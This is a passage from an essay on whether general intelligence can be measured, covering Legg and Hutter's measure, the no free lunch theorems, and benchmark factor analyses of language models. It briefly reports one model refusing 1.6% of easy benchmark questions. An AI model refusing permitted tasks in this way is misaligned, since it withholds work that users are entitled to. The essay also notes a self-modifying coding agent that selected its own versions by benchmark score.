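Using physics to choose the machine requires more than the principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical system, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* appeals to. If the principle is true, no physical device can give complexities that are lower than a universal machine's by more than a constant. This extends the invariance theorem to physical devices, but doesn't determine which device to use.

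We could instead look for a machine on which the laws of our physics have a short program. This would rule out many rigged machines, but probably not all, since one could add a dogmatic rule to a machine that describes physics well. The length of the laws also depends on the notation used to write them, so the problem of relabelling returns.

A newer idea is to derive the weights from data about the world. Bauwens and colleagues suggest, half seriously, that large language models could supply probabilities in place of 2^(−K) when statisticians judge whether an event is too simple to be a coincidence. Because the models have learned from a huge amount of data produced by people and nature, things familiar to us would count as simple. But people would have to agree on which model and which training data to use. Legg and Hutter similarly suggest measuring complexity relative to knowledge of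 the world. Under either proposal, an agent's score would depend on what that knowledge contains.

The view behind all these difficulties is common among philosophers who study learning from evidence. As Sterkenburg (2026) describes it in *Solomonoff Induction*, a prior expresses assumptions about the world that suit some circumstances and not others, so no prior is universal. Sterkenburg adds that even considering only computable patterns requires an assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate. Legg and Hutter justified the same restriction partly with a claim about physics, so Υ depends on an empirical assumption before anyone has chosen a machine.

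There are good practical reasons to use facts about our world in setting the weights. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with considerable knowledge of it, and that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. Such agents would score higher if environments resembling our world had more weight.

Taken far enough, though, this repair turns Υ into the measure that rwallace's argument requires. If our world follows computable rules, someone could build Hibbard's machine with our world as the chosen environment. Υ would then be almost exactly half of an agent's expected reward in our world. The formula would still be Legg and Hutter's, and a program with enough computing power could still work out from its code whether a change raised its score. But it would need observations to find out whether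 the environment built into the machine was our world.

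## Whether the no free lunch theorems exclude general ability

Hibbard found that every agent gets the same score when environments are weighted equally and never return to an earlier state. This result is closely related to the no free lunch theorems, which show, roughly, that no problem-solving method beats any other if every possible problem counts equally. Some researchers conclude that general intelligence cannot exist. If they are right, a program that modifies itself can only trade ability at some problems for ability at others.

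### What Wolpert and Macready proved

The best-known of these theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, is about search. Imagine a row of closed boxes, each with a number inside. A search algorithm opens one box at a time and uses the numbers it has found so far to choose the next box. A function, in this setting, is one complete way of filling the boxes. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact statement:

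sum over all f of δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = sum over all f of δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Here a and b are any two search algorithms and f is a function. Y(f, m, a) is the list of numbers that a finds in its first m steps on f, and c is any rule for scoring such a list, for example by its highest number. δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise, so each side of the equation counts the functions on which one of the algorithms scores exactly k. The two counts are equal for every k. If all functions are equally likely, any two algorithms therefore have the same average score and the same chance of an excellent or terrible score.

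The theorem has four conditions:

- There are finitely many boxes, and finitely many numbers that could be in them.
- The algorithm never opens the same box twice. An algorithm that tends to repeat itself can meet this condition by keeping a record of the boxes it has opened.
- The score depends only on the numbers found, so computing time costs nothing.
- The sum includes every possible function and counts each one once.

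This is because, when all functions are equally likely, every way of filling the closed boxes remains equally likely whatever the algorithm has found in the open ones. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that an algorithm heading downhill then does as well at finding high ground as one heading uphill.

A companion theorem covers learning from examples, where a program sees the correct labels for some items and has to guess the rest. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, show that if all ways of labelling the items are equally likely, every program will on average get half of its guesses wrong when there are two labels, and nine in ten wrong when there are ten. On this assumption, a program that had seen only blue skies for a thousand years would have no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow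 rather than a green one.

### Two boxes

The smallest interesting case has two boxes, each containing 0 or 1, so there are four possible functions. The aim is to find a 1 on the first try.

| First box | Second box | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Chance that the first box holds a 1 | | 1/2 | 2/3 |
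| Chance that the second box holds a 1 | | 1/2 | 1/3 |

With equal weights, each box holds a 1 in two cases out of four, so it makes no difference which one an algorithm opens first. This tie depends on the weights, because with the unequal weights an algorithm that starts with the first box succeeds twice as often as one that starts with the second.

But unequal weights don't always give one algorithm an advantage. Suppose two empty boxes (0 and 0) have a weight of 7/10 and the other three functions have 1/10 each. Each box then has a 2/10 chance of holding a 1. Igel and Toussaint proved that all algorithms tie on every score exactly when functions that are rearrangements of each other have equal weight. This example meets that condition because the only rearrangements, "1 then 0" and "0 then 1", both have a weight of 1/10.

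Weights picked at random would have zero probability of meeting this condition. Weights that reflect ordinary knowledge about a problem also tend to violate it. For example, heights on a map rarely jump from sea level to a mountain top in one step, but they would if someone shuffled the points. Violating the condition guarantees only that some algorithm is better than another by some way of scoring, which Igel and Toussaint jokingly call the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". The advantage may be small, and someone still has to find the better algorithm.

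### From the theorem to "no general intelligence"

In his 2017 essay, which MIRI quotes at length, Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion. He wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that "we know this for a fact" from the no free lunch theorem. He added that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, we can understand it only with respect to a specific problem.

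This argument works only if general intelligence requires beating chance on an equally weighted average of all possible problems. Hardly anyone uses the term that way. We call someone a good driver if they can handle most cars on most roads, even though an engineer could build a car whose steering wheel turned the wheels at random. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial, and said that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

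Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, give a longer version of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They hold that a goal for AI research must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that existing definitions of artificial general intelligence each fail at least one of these tests. They consider definitions based on human abilities inconsistent because human abilities are not general. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment.

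They support the charge of infeasibility with the no free lunch theorem and an argument about energy, and they present the two as the same point in different words. A system with finite energy can use it on a few tasks or spread it over infinitely many, in which case the energy for each approaches zero.

The no free lunch theorem and the energy argument are separate, because the theorem ignores the resources that computing uses. The theorem doesn't apply to Υ, because Υ gives simple environments more weight. Υ also doesn't require an agent to do well in every environment, since it only adds up how well the agent does. The energy argument assumes that a system divides its energy evenly among tasks and that nothing it learns for one task helps with another. But a system could use half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next and so on, which leaves some for every task. Learning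 arithmetic also helps with both accounting and carpentry.

Goldfeder and colleagues have better evidence that specialisation often improves performance. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at them if the tasks compete for the same capacity. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made large gains with a design and training data chosen for that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system asked to predict protein shapes and fold laundry would predict the shapes less well than a specialist, unless it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. They concede a lot with this exception, because a program made of specialised parts is still one program, and its abilities could be very broad.

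Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of general intelligence. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They do not specify what makes a task useful. They measure this intelligence by how fast the system learns new skills. Their definition is close to Chollet's, but they object to calling such a system general and to using human performance as the benchmark.

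The no free lunch theorems apply to this proposal as much as to the definitions it is meant to replace. If all ways of labelling a set of items count equally, no program learns faster on average than any other, meaning that none guesses unseen labels better after the same number of examples. Superhuman adaptable intelligence escapes this result only because it leaves out useless tasks, and a definition of general intelligence can leave them out too. The remaining disagreement is partly about words, since many people would call a system general if it could learn to outdo humans at everything they do. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that treating humans as the model of generality has led people to aim too low.

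### Most functions have no pattern

Problems with any pattern in them are so rare that performance on them barely affects an equally weighted average. A function on a finite set can be written out as a string of values, so we can measure its complexity by K. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the standard limit on how many strings have short programs. At most about one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself, and at most about one in 500 million has one at least 30 bits shorter. Equal weighting therefore puts nearly all the weight on functions whose values look like coin tosses, which no method can predict.

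The same arithmetic shows that a method can have general ability while doing only slightly worse than chance elsewhere. Suppose a method's guesses are 50 percentage points better than chance on one function in 500. The theorem requires it to lose the same total on the other 499, which averages only about 0.1 of a percentage point each. In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky admits that this lunch isn't free but calls it "not all that expensive". Wolpert also notes that the theorems allow one algorithm to sometimes beat another by a margin that the other never achieves in return.

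*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the theorems absurd for any real situation, and objects that the theorems would make general learning futile, which contradicts our experience. But Wolpert never claimed that all functions are equally likely in the real world. He uses equal weights to compare algorithms, and insists that showing the real weights to be unequal doesn't show which algorithm to use, as the example with weights of 7/10 and 1/10 illustrates. Someone who believes in general ability therefore has to say something about what the real weights are.

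### Weighting functions by simplicity

Lattimore and Hutter respond by giving simple functions more weight, as Υ does with environments. They proved that some program then gets fewer than half its guesses wrong on average, if there are two labels, enough items, and only a fixed number of items left to guess. The program in their proof uses very little structure. If every label it has seen is 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. This works because the function that is always 1 is so simple that its weight stays above a fixed level however many items there are. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

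They get a more useful guarantee from a program that always adopts the simplest rule that fits the labels it has seen. If it sees a small, well-chosen share of the labels, its error rate is at most roughly

2 × (complexity of the true rule) / (number of labels seen)

Suppose the true rule takes 500 bits to describe and the program sees 100,000 labels out of a million. The formula gives an error rate of 1%, though the constant terms it leaves out could raise this slightly. If the labels are random, describing them takes about as many bits as there are items, so the formula gives no guarantee about the error rate.

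The choice of examples also matters. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its own first digit. If the program is given only the first eight strings, every label is 0, so it will probably adopt the rule "always 0" and get the other eight wrong. Given a random selection, it would probably find the right rule, though Lattimore and Hutter admit that sixteen items are too few for the theory to be reliable. No computer can run this program exactly, because that would require identifying the simplest rule, but ordinary compression software can approximate it.

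Wolpert replies, correctly, that Lattimore and Hutter have not refuted the theorems. They assumed a particular set of weights and showed that some algorithms do better under those weights, which the theorems allow. Lattimore and Hutter accept that they have assumed a bias, but call it universal because it doesn't favour one kind of structure over another. That defence is open to the objections about choosing a reference machine.

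Simplicity also helps less with search than with prediction. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, consider needle-in-a-haystack functions. Suppose one of a million boxes holds a 1 and the rest hold 0. This function is simple, because describing it takes only a short program to fill in the zeros and about 20 bits to give the number of the box with the 1. But opening a box that holds 0 gives no clue to which of the remaining boxes holds the 1, so if the 1 is equally likely to be anywhere, even the best search needs about 500,000 tries on average.

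Because these functions are simple, they keep a fixed share of the weight however many boxes there are. Everitt and colleagues proved that the average number of tries needed to find the highest value therefore grows in proportion to the number of boxes, even when the weights favour simplicity. The share may be so small that this hardly matters in practice, but a program could still be excellent at finding patterns in general without having a general method of search.

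### Evidence from real data

It is an empirical question whether real problems have enough in common for one program to handle many of them, and Goldblum and colleagues tested it in several ways. In one test, they trained neural networks to predict the labels in various datasets, then counted the bits needed to store each network and correct its mistakes. For most datasets, this took far fewer bits than listing the labels. Random labels would almost never allow such a saving.

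Goldblum and colleagues also trained networks designed for photographs on tables of data, such as records of airline delays and clicks on adverts. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained the network to predict the row's label. These images had none of the spatial structure that such networks exploit, but the networks still did well. The researchers could explain almost all of this success by the simplicity of the rules that the networks had learned.

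Language models showed a similar preference for simplicity. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate, and its larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained copies of its predecessor, GPT-2, whose parameters were random, produced simple sequences more often than chance would. So the preference comes partly from the networks' design and not only from their training data.

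Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real datasets share enough structure to remove the limits the theorems seem to impose. But people usually collect a dataset because they expect to predict something from it, so these datasets may be more orderly than the world in general. This is less of a problem for the view that intelligence is relative to a regular world, because that view concerns the tasks programs are likely to face, and people choose most of those tasks too.

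### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had argued publicly against general intelligence before the 2026 paper. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes his December 2025 exchange with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On a podcast, LeCun said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play worse than machines because they cannot remember and explore enough possible moves.

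Hassabis answered on the social network X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people could have invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

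Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that plays much better. The example shows that people are not the best at everything, which Hassabis had already accepted, but not that their abilities are narrow.

The appeal to Turing machines is also weak, because being able to compute something is different from being able to learn it efficiently. An ordinary computer is universal too, but it learns nothing until someone gives it a program for learning. With unlimited data, even a very poor learner meets Hassabis's standard. Any function on a finite set is computable, because a program can list its values, and a program that memorised every example would eventually learn any such function. For a function of 30 yes-or-no questions, it would need about a billion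 examples, and it could only guess the value for any combination of answers it had not yet seen. The no free lunch theorem for learning is about these unseen cases, so Hassabis's claim about Turing machines does not answer the theorem, even if it is true.

To learn from fewer examples, a program has to find a short rule that fits them, and the search can be too slow to be practical, as it is for the program Smith constructed. Universality does remove one obstacle, since a system cannot learn a rule it cannot carry out. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input. This prevents them from carrying out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

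Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, their limited memory, time and attention restrict them to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but it again counts every function equally, and nearly all the functions outside that fraction have no pattern. The fraction could be tiny and still include almost every task people care about.

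Hassabis accepts some specialisation and LeCun accepts that people can learn a remarkable range of things, so they disagree mainly about how wide a range should count as "general". In 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun suggested that solving new problems without any prior training shows real intelligence. The ability to do this across many kinds of problem is close to what other people mean by general intelligence.

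### What the theorem establishes about programs and worlds

For Wolpert, the main significance of the theorem for search is that an algorithm that does particularly well on some functions must do correspondingly badly on the rest. How well it does in practice therefore depends on which functions it faces. Wolpert expresses this in a formula for the chance that an algorithm achieves a particular score:

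chance of the score = sum over all f of P(f) × D(f)

P(f) is the probability that the world presents the function f, and D(f) is the probability that the algorithm gets that score on f. If the algorithm opens the first box, the values of D for finding a 1 are 0, 1, 0 and 1, in the order of the table. With the unequal weights, the sum is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

D contains all the information about the algorithm, and P contains all the information about the world. This strongly supports rwallace's premise that whether a change improves a program depends on the world as well as on the program. With enough computing power, a program could work out D from its own code, but it could not work out P unless someone had stored that information in the code. Legg and Hutter's measure is consistent with the formula because they chose the weights themselves.

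The formula also applies to programs that test their own modifications. Wolpert imagines two scientists who have the same set of learning algorithms and test each one on data it was not trained on. One adopts the algorithm with the best results, and the other adopts the one with the worst. Averaged equally over all possible functions, the second scientist's predictions about new cases are as good as the first's. Wolpert knows of nobody who would prefer the second method, but says no one has managed to state precisely the assumption about the world that justifies the first.

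Engineers often assume that new cases will come from the same source as their test examples. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that testing is very reliable under this assumption. If someone picks the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 examples, there is a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's error rate on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result.

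The two results are compatible. In a patternless world, hardly any model would score well above chance on 20,000 examples, so the test would rarely mislead anyone. If a model did score well by luck, Wolpert's theorem implies that it would do no better than chance on cases it had not seen. A program that keeps whichever version of itself tests best therefore relies on new cases resembling the old ones.

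## Whether measured abilities behave like a single quantity

Researchers have tested hundreds of language models on dozens of benchmarks, which provides plenty of evidence on how far success at some tasks carries over to others. If ability is mostly a property of the program, a model that beats another on one benchmark should usually beat it on the rest, and should still beat it when the questions are presented differently. If ability is relational, changing the benchmark or the presentation should often change the models' ranking. If intelligence is relative to a regular world, the ranking should mostly hold for the tasks people actually set and become less reliable as tasks get more unusual.

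None of this follows from Legg and Hutter's measure. Agents A and B in the toy case each had an exact Υ, although each beat the other in some environment. But a single number is much more useful if it indicates how a program will do on tasks nobody has tried yet.

### How to extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or g, accounted for this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies Spearman's idea to language models.

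The method starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher rescales the columns to have the same average and spread, then calculates the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 1 means two columns rise and fall together exactly, 0 means they have no such relationship, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls. The researcher then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the columns that varies most from model to model. If all its weights are positive, it is a general factor, and its strength is the share of the table's variation it accounts for.

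If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the share is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair among five benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 60% of the variance in scores. It would still account for 20% if the five benchmarks were uncorrelated, and for 50% if there were only two uncorrelated benchmarks, so a high percentage means less when there are few tests. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer.

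A general factor can be very strong and still be no help in choosing between two similar models. Suppose four models have these scores:

| Model | Algebra | Map reading |
|---|---|---|
| Older model P | 30 | 20 |
| Older model Q | 20 | 30 |
| Newer model R | 90 | 80 |
| Newer model S | 80 | 90 |

The correlation between the two tests is about 0.95, and one factor accounts for 97% of the variation. But within each generation, the model that is better at algebra is worse at reading maps, and R and S score the same on the general factor. A program that compares itself with a slightly modified copy usually chooses between models like R and S, not between P and R.

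### Factors in language models

Until about 2023 there were too few capable language models for this kind of analysis. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 in an early attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest, accounting for 33% of the variation that the tests shared.

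Soon afterwards, Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, plus a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing. According to Krakauer, their sample was 591 models and 12 benchmarks. The 65.6% is the square of the benchmarks' average correlation with the general factor, 0.81. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

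These two results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension and reasoning factors had a correlation of 0.51, so a more general factor could underlie both. Burnell and colleagues also derived their factors from the data, whereas Ilić and Gignac specified a structure in advance and tested how well it fitted. The number of factors researchers find therefore depends partly on their method.

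Ilić and Gignac also asked whether their factor was intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skills already acquired. According to Krakauer, they favoured achievement, because they found little evidence of an ability to solve new kinds of problem. A pupil who has studied every subject hard will do well in every exam, and a model trained on most of the internet could do well on many different tests for the same reason.

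Krakauer's own analysis covers 19 models, each scored on the same five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Some of this is the effect shown in the toy table, since later models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer therefore compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The average correlation between benchmarks was then 0.71. With that correlation, the formula gives one component 77% of the variation, which is also what Krakauer found. So, unlike the models in the toy table, real models that beat the expected score on one benchmark tended to beat it on the others. Adjusting for release date doesn't fully remove the problem, because companies release large and small models at the same time, and the large ones are usually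 better at everything.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as models have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among the latest four. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to establish a trend. The fall could also have occurred because every model scored close to 100% on a benchmark, since the remaining variation is then mostly noise and correlations with other benchmarks shrink.

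Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, the five benchmarks have mostly negative correlations with each other, averaging −0.24. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because removing the general factor from five benchmarks would by itself produce an average of about −0.25. Subtracting what a model's five scores have in common leaves remainders that nearly cancel out, so some must be positive and others negative. The positive correlations that remained, between competition mathematics and advanced science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53), are more informative.

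### One number for 179 models

The most ambitious attempt to give every model one number is an index from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Nobody had run most of the models on most of the benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the table was empty. They assumed that each score follows this formula:

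score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100% along an S-shaped curve, with 50% where capability equals difficulty. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores.

The scale needs a fixed point, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The gap between their predicted scores is larger on harder benchmarks, where neither model is near the top of the curve.

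The single number fits fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 known scores, it accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in models' scores. It also helps to predict how long a task a model can complete (measured by the time people need for it), although it was not fitted to that data. It accounts for 85% of the variation in this length on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough models in common with the data on task length.

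The exceptions have a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues mention a separate analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, which its author called "Claudiness", combining strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. They say that one number cannot fully describe a model and that they used one for simplicity.

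SWE-bench Verified was also one of the benchmarks that predicted task length less accurately than guessing the average would have. Ho and colleagues included benchmarks with as few as five models in common, so this may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about systems like Sakana AI's coding agent, which used SWE-bench to decide which versions of itself were best.

The index has its own version of the problem of weighting environments. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty, its questions count about twice as much, although the questions and answers are the same. A model's measured capability therefore depends on how people divided the questions into benchmarks, as well as on which questions they wrote.

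### Ability and performance

A model's benchmark score reflects how hard the questions are as well as how good the model is. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to separate the two in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and described each level from 0 to "5 or above". GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people.

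Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions whose demands on other scales are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, answered 62% of one set of science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions to the set would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The researchers conclude that performance is a property of a model and a set of questions together, whereas ability is a property of the model.

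If they are right, a model's abilities should predict how it does on questions from elsewhere. To test this, they trained a predictor for each of 15 models to estimate, from a question's ratings, whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured accuracy, in effect, as the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.50, and so does using only the model's average score, because every question then gets the same estimate.

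| Questions used to test the predictor | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.81 |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 |

A much larger predictor, a language model trained on the text of the questions, matched the first figure but reached only 0.79 on new tasks and did far worse on new benchmarks. So something about each model carries over to unfamiliar tasks, but less reliably as the tasks become less familiar. We would expect this if intelligence is relative to a regular world.

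Describing a model this way takes 18 numbers, however, and the models do not rank in the same order on all of them. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning improved when developers trained models to think step by step before answering, even in small models that knew much less. Whether a small reasoning model is better than a large ordinary one therefore depends on which ability is measured.

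One scale, "atypicality", also measures something outside both the model and the question. It rates how unlikely it is that a question has already appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. Zhou and colleagues include it because models may have memorised familiar questions. If enough websites copied a question, it could become less atypical even though its wording stayed the same.

The version that Zhou and colleagues published in 2026 shows how misleading a benchmark's label can be. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. Anyone who had seen only one result could have concluded that the model can reason or that it can't, depending on the test. The questions in the second test are rated as demanding far more reasoning, which explains the difference.

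### Reliability on easy questions

The models in these studies are now old, but Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested the latest ones in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The set consists of 136 original questions, each with three close variants. Each of 18 models tried every question six times.

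The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, the probability that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this score. A model with 97% accuracy whose mistakes were purely random would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions, some of which a model never gets right.

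The stricter score makes the differences between models much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when the models had to be consistent. But the order of the 18 models hardly changes, with only two pairs of neighbours swapping places.

The models' order also stays mostly the same across different kinds of question. Kelly and colleagues report separate results for mathematical and visual questions, and the correlation between the models' ranks on the two, calculated from their figures, is about 0.90. Among the top nine models, whose scores are closer together, it is about 0.71. There are some clear exceptions. For example, Gemini 4 Hydrogen beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 93% to 83% on mathematical questions but lost by 62% to 48% on visual ones.

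Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had gotten wrong, so these results don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks. Some of the failures also had little to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which alone lowered its stricter score by about four points.

### Changing the setting

So far, the models have answered different questions under much the same conditions. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) kept the questions the same and changed how models had to answer. They too found a general factor, in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They then gave a smaller group of models tests that psychologists use on people, including Raven's matrices, where the task is to work out the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid. In a version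 with symbols instead of pictures, the models either chose from eight answers or wrote their own.

| Model | Choosing from eight answers | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 ranks last of the three models in one column and first in the other. With only 200 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but GPT-5 went from roughly level with Claude to 22 points ahead. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in the other two models after it used up their space for answers.

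How a task was presented also affected scores. In another test, models had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes they knew to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image, and 0.99 when it also had a description in words, although the description added no information about the boxes. People did about equally well either way.

Users can often choose how much a model thinks before it answers, and Kelly and colleagues tested this setting too. The table gives their stricter score for the five best models.

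| Model | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 68.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% | 80.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra, scored nine points higher than the older version at the highest effort but almost seven points lower at low effort, where it used much less reasoning than the older version did. The margins of error are between four and eight points, so the older version may not really be better at low effort. But the size of the improvement clearly depended on the setting, and anyone who tested only at low effort would have had no reason to adopt the new version.

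Someone who thinks that intelligence belongs to the program has a good reply to this last example. For Legg and Hutter, an agent is a complete rule for choosing actions. The same model follows different rules at low and high effort, so it is two agents, and their different scores are unsurprising. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores also often depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on the scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools. The same reply applies here, because a model with a calculator is a different agent from the same model without one.

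However, the reply implies that only the model together with its settings and tools has a definite ability, and that the model alone has none. Bennett similarly argued that software has no behaviour without a machine to interpret it. The reply also does not explain Haznitrama and colleagues' results with pictures. Adding a description in words changed the input GPT-5 received but not the rule it followed, so it was a change of environment by Legg and Hutter's definitions.

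### The case against a single line

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, gives a more general reason to doubt that one number can rank all intelligent beings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and they see no principled way to list and weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, equally plausible one would give a very different result.

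Choosing the weights raises the same problem as choosing a reference machine, but without the mathematics. How much the choice matters depends on the scores, because the weights matter mainly when each system wins on many tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept part of this, saying that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". They doubt, for example, that solving verbal puzzles and seeing are one ability. Among the models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the corresponding correlation is strong, so a single scale loses less information than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest.

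Their argument is much stronger when the comparison includes people. Kelly and colleagues had four people try each of 315 candidate questions. The people scored highest on visual questions (84%) and lowest on mathematical ones (76%), whereas the models scored lowest on visual questions (83%) and highest on mathematical ones (98%). Across 19 narrower types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The people and models did not answer exactly the same set, and the questions were chosen to make models fail, but neither fact obviously explains the reversed order.

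Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar contrast. In the test with hidden tokens, people mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, and they were nearly perfect once they could see a record of their moves. The models always had such a record, but several still failed almost completely on the harder image version.

A single scale of difficulty may therefore work well for language models but badly for a mixed group of models and people. That alone would not make the models less intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the odd mistakes of image classifiers to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence.

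### What a general factor is evidence of

A general factor summarises a table of scores without explaining it, just as a price index summarises prices without causing them to rise. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that correlations like Spearman's could arise without a single underlying ability if each test drew on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities. Language models' scores on different tests could also correlate for other reasons. Krakauer points out that the models train on overlapping collections of text, that nearly all share the same basic design, and that companies work to improve their results on well-known benchmarks.

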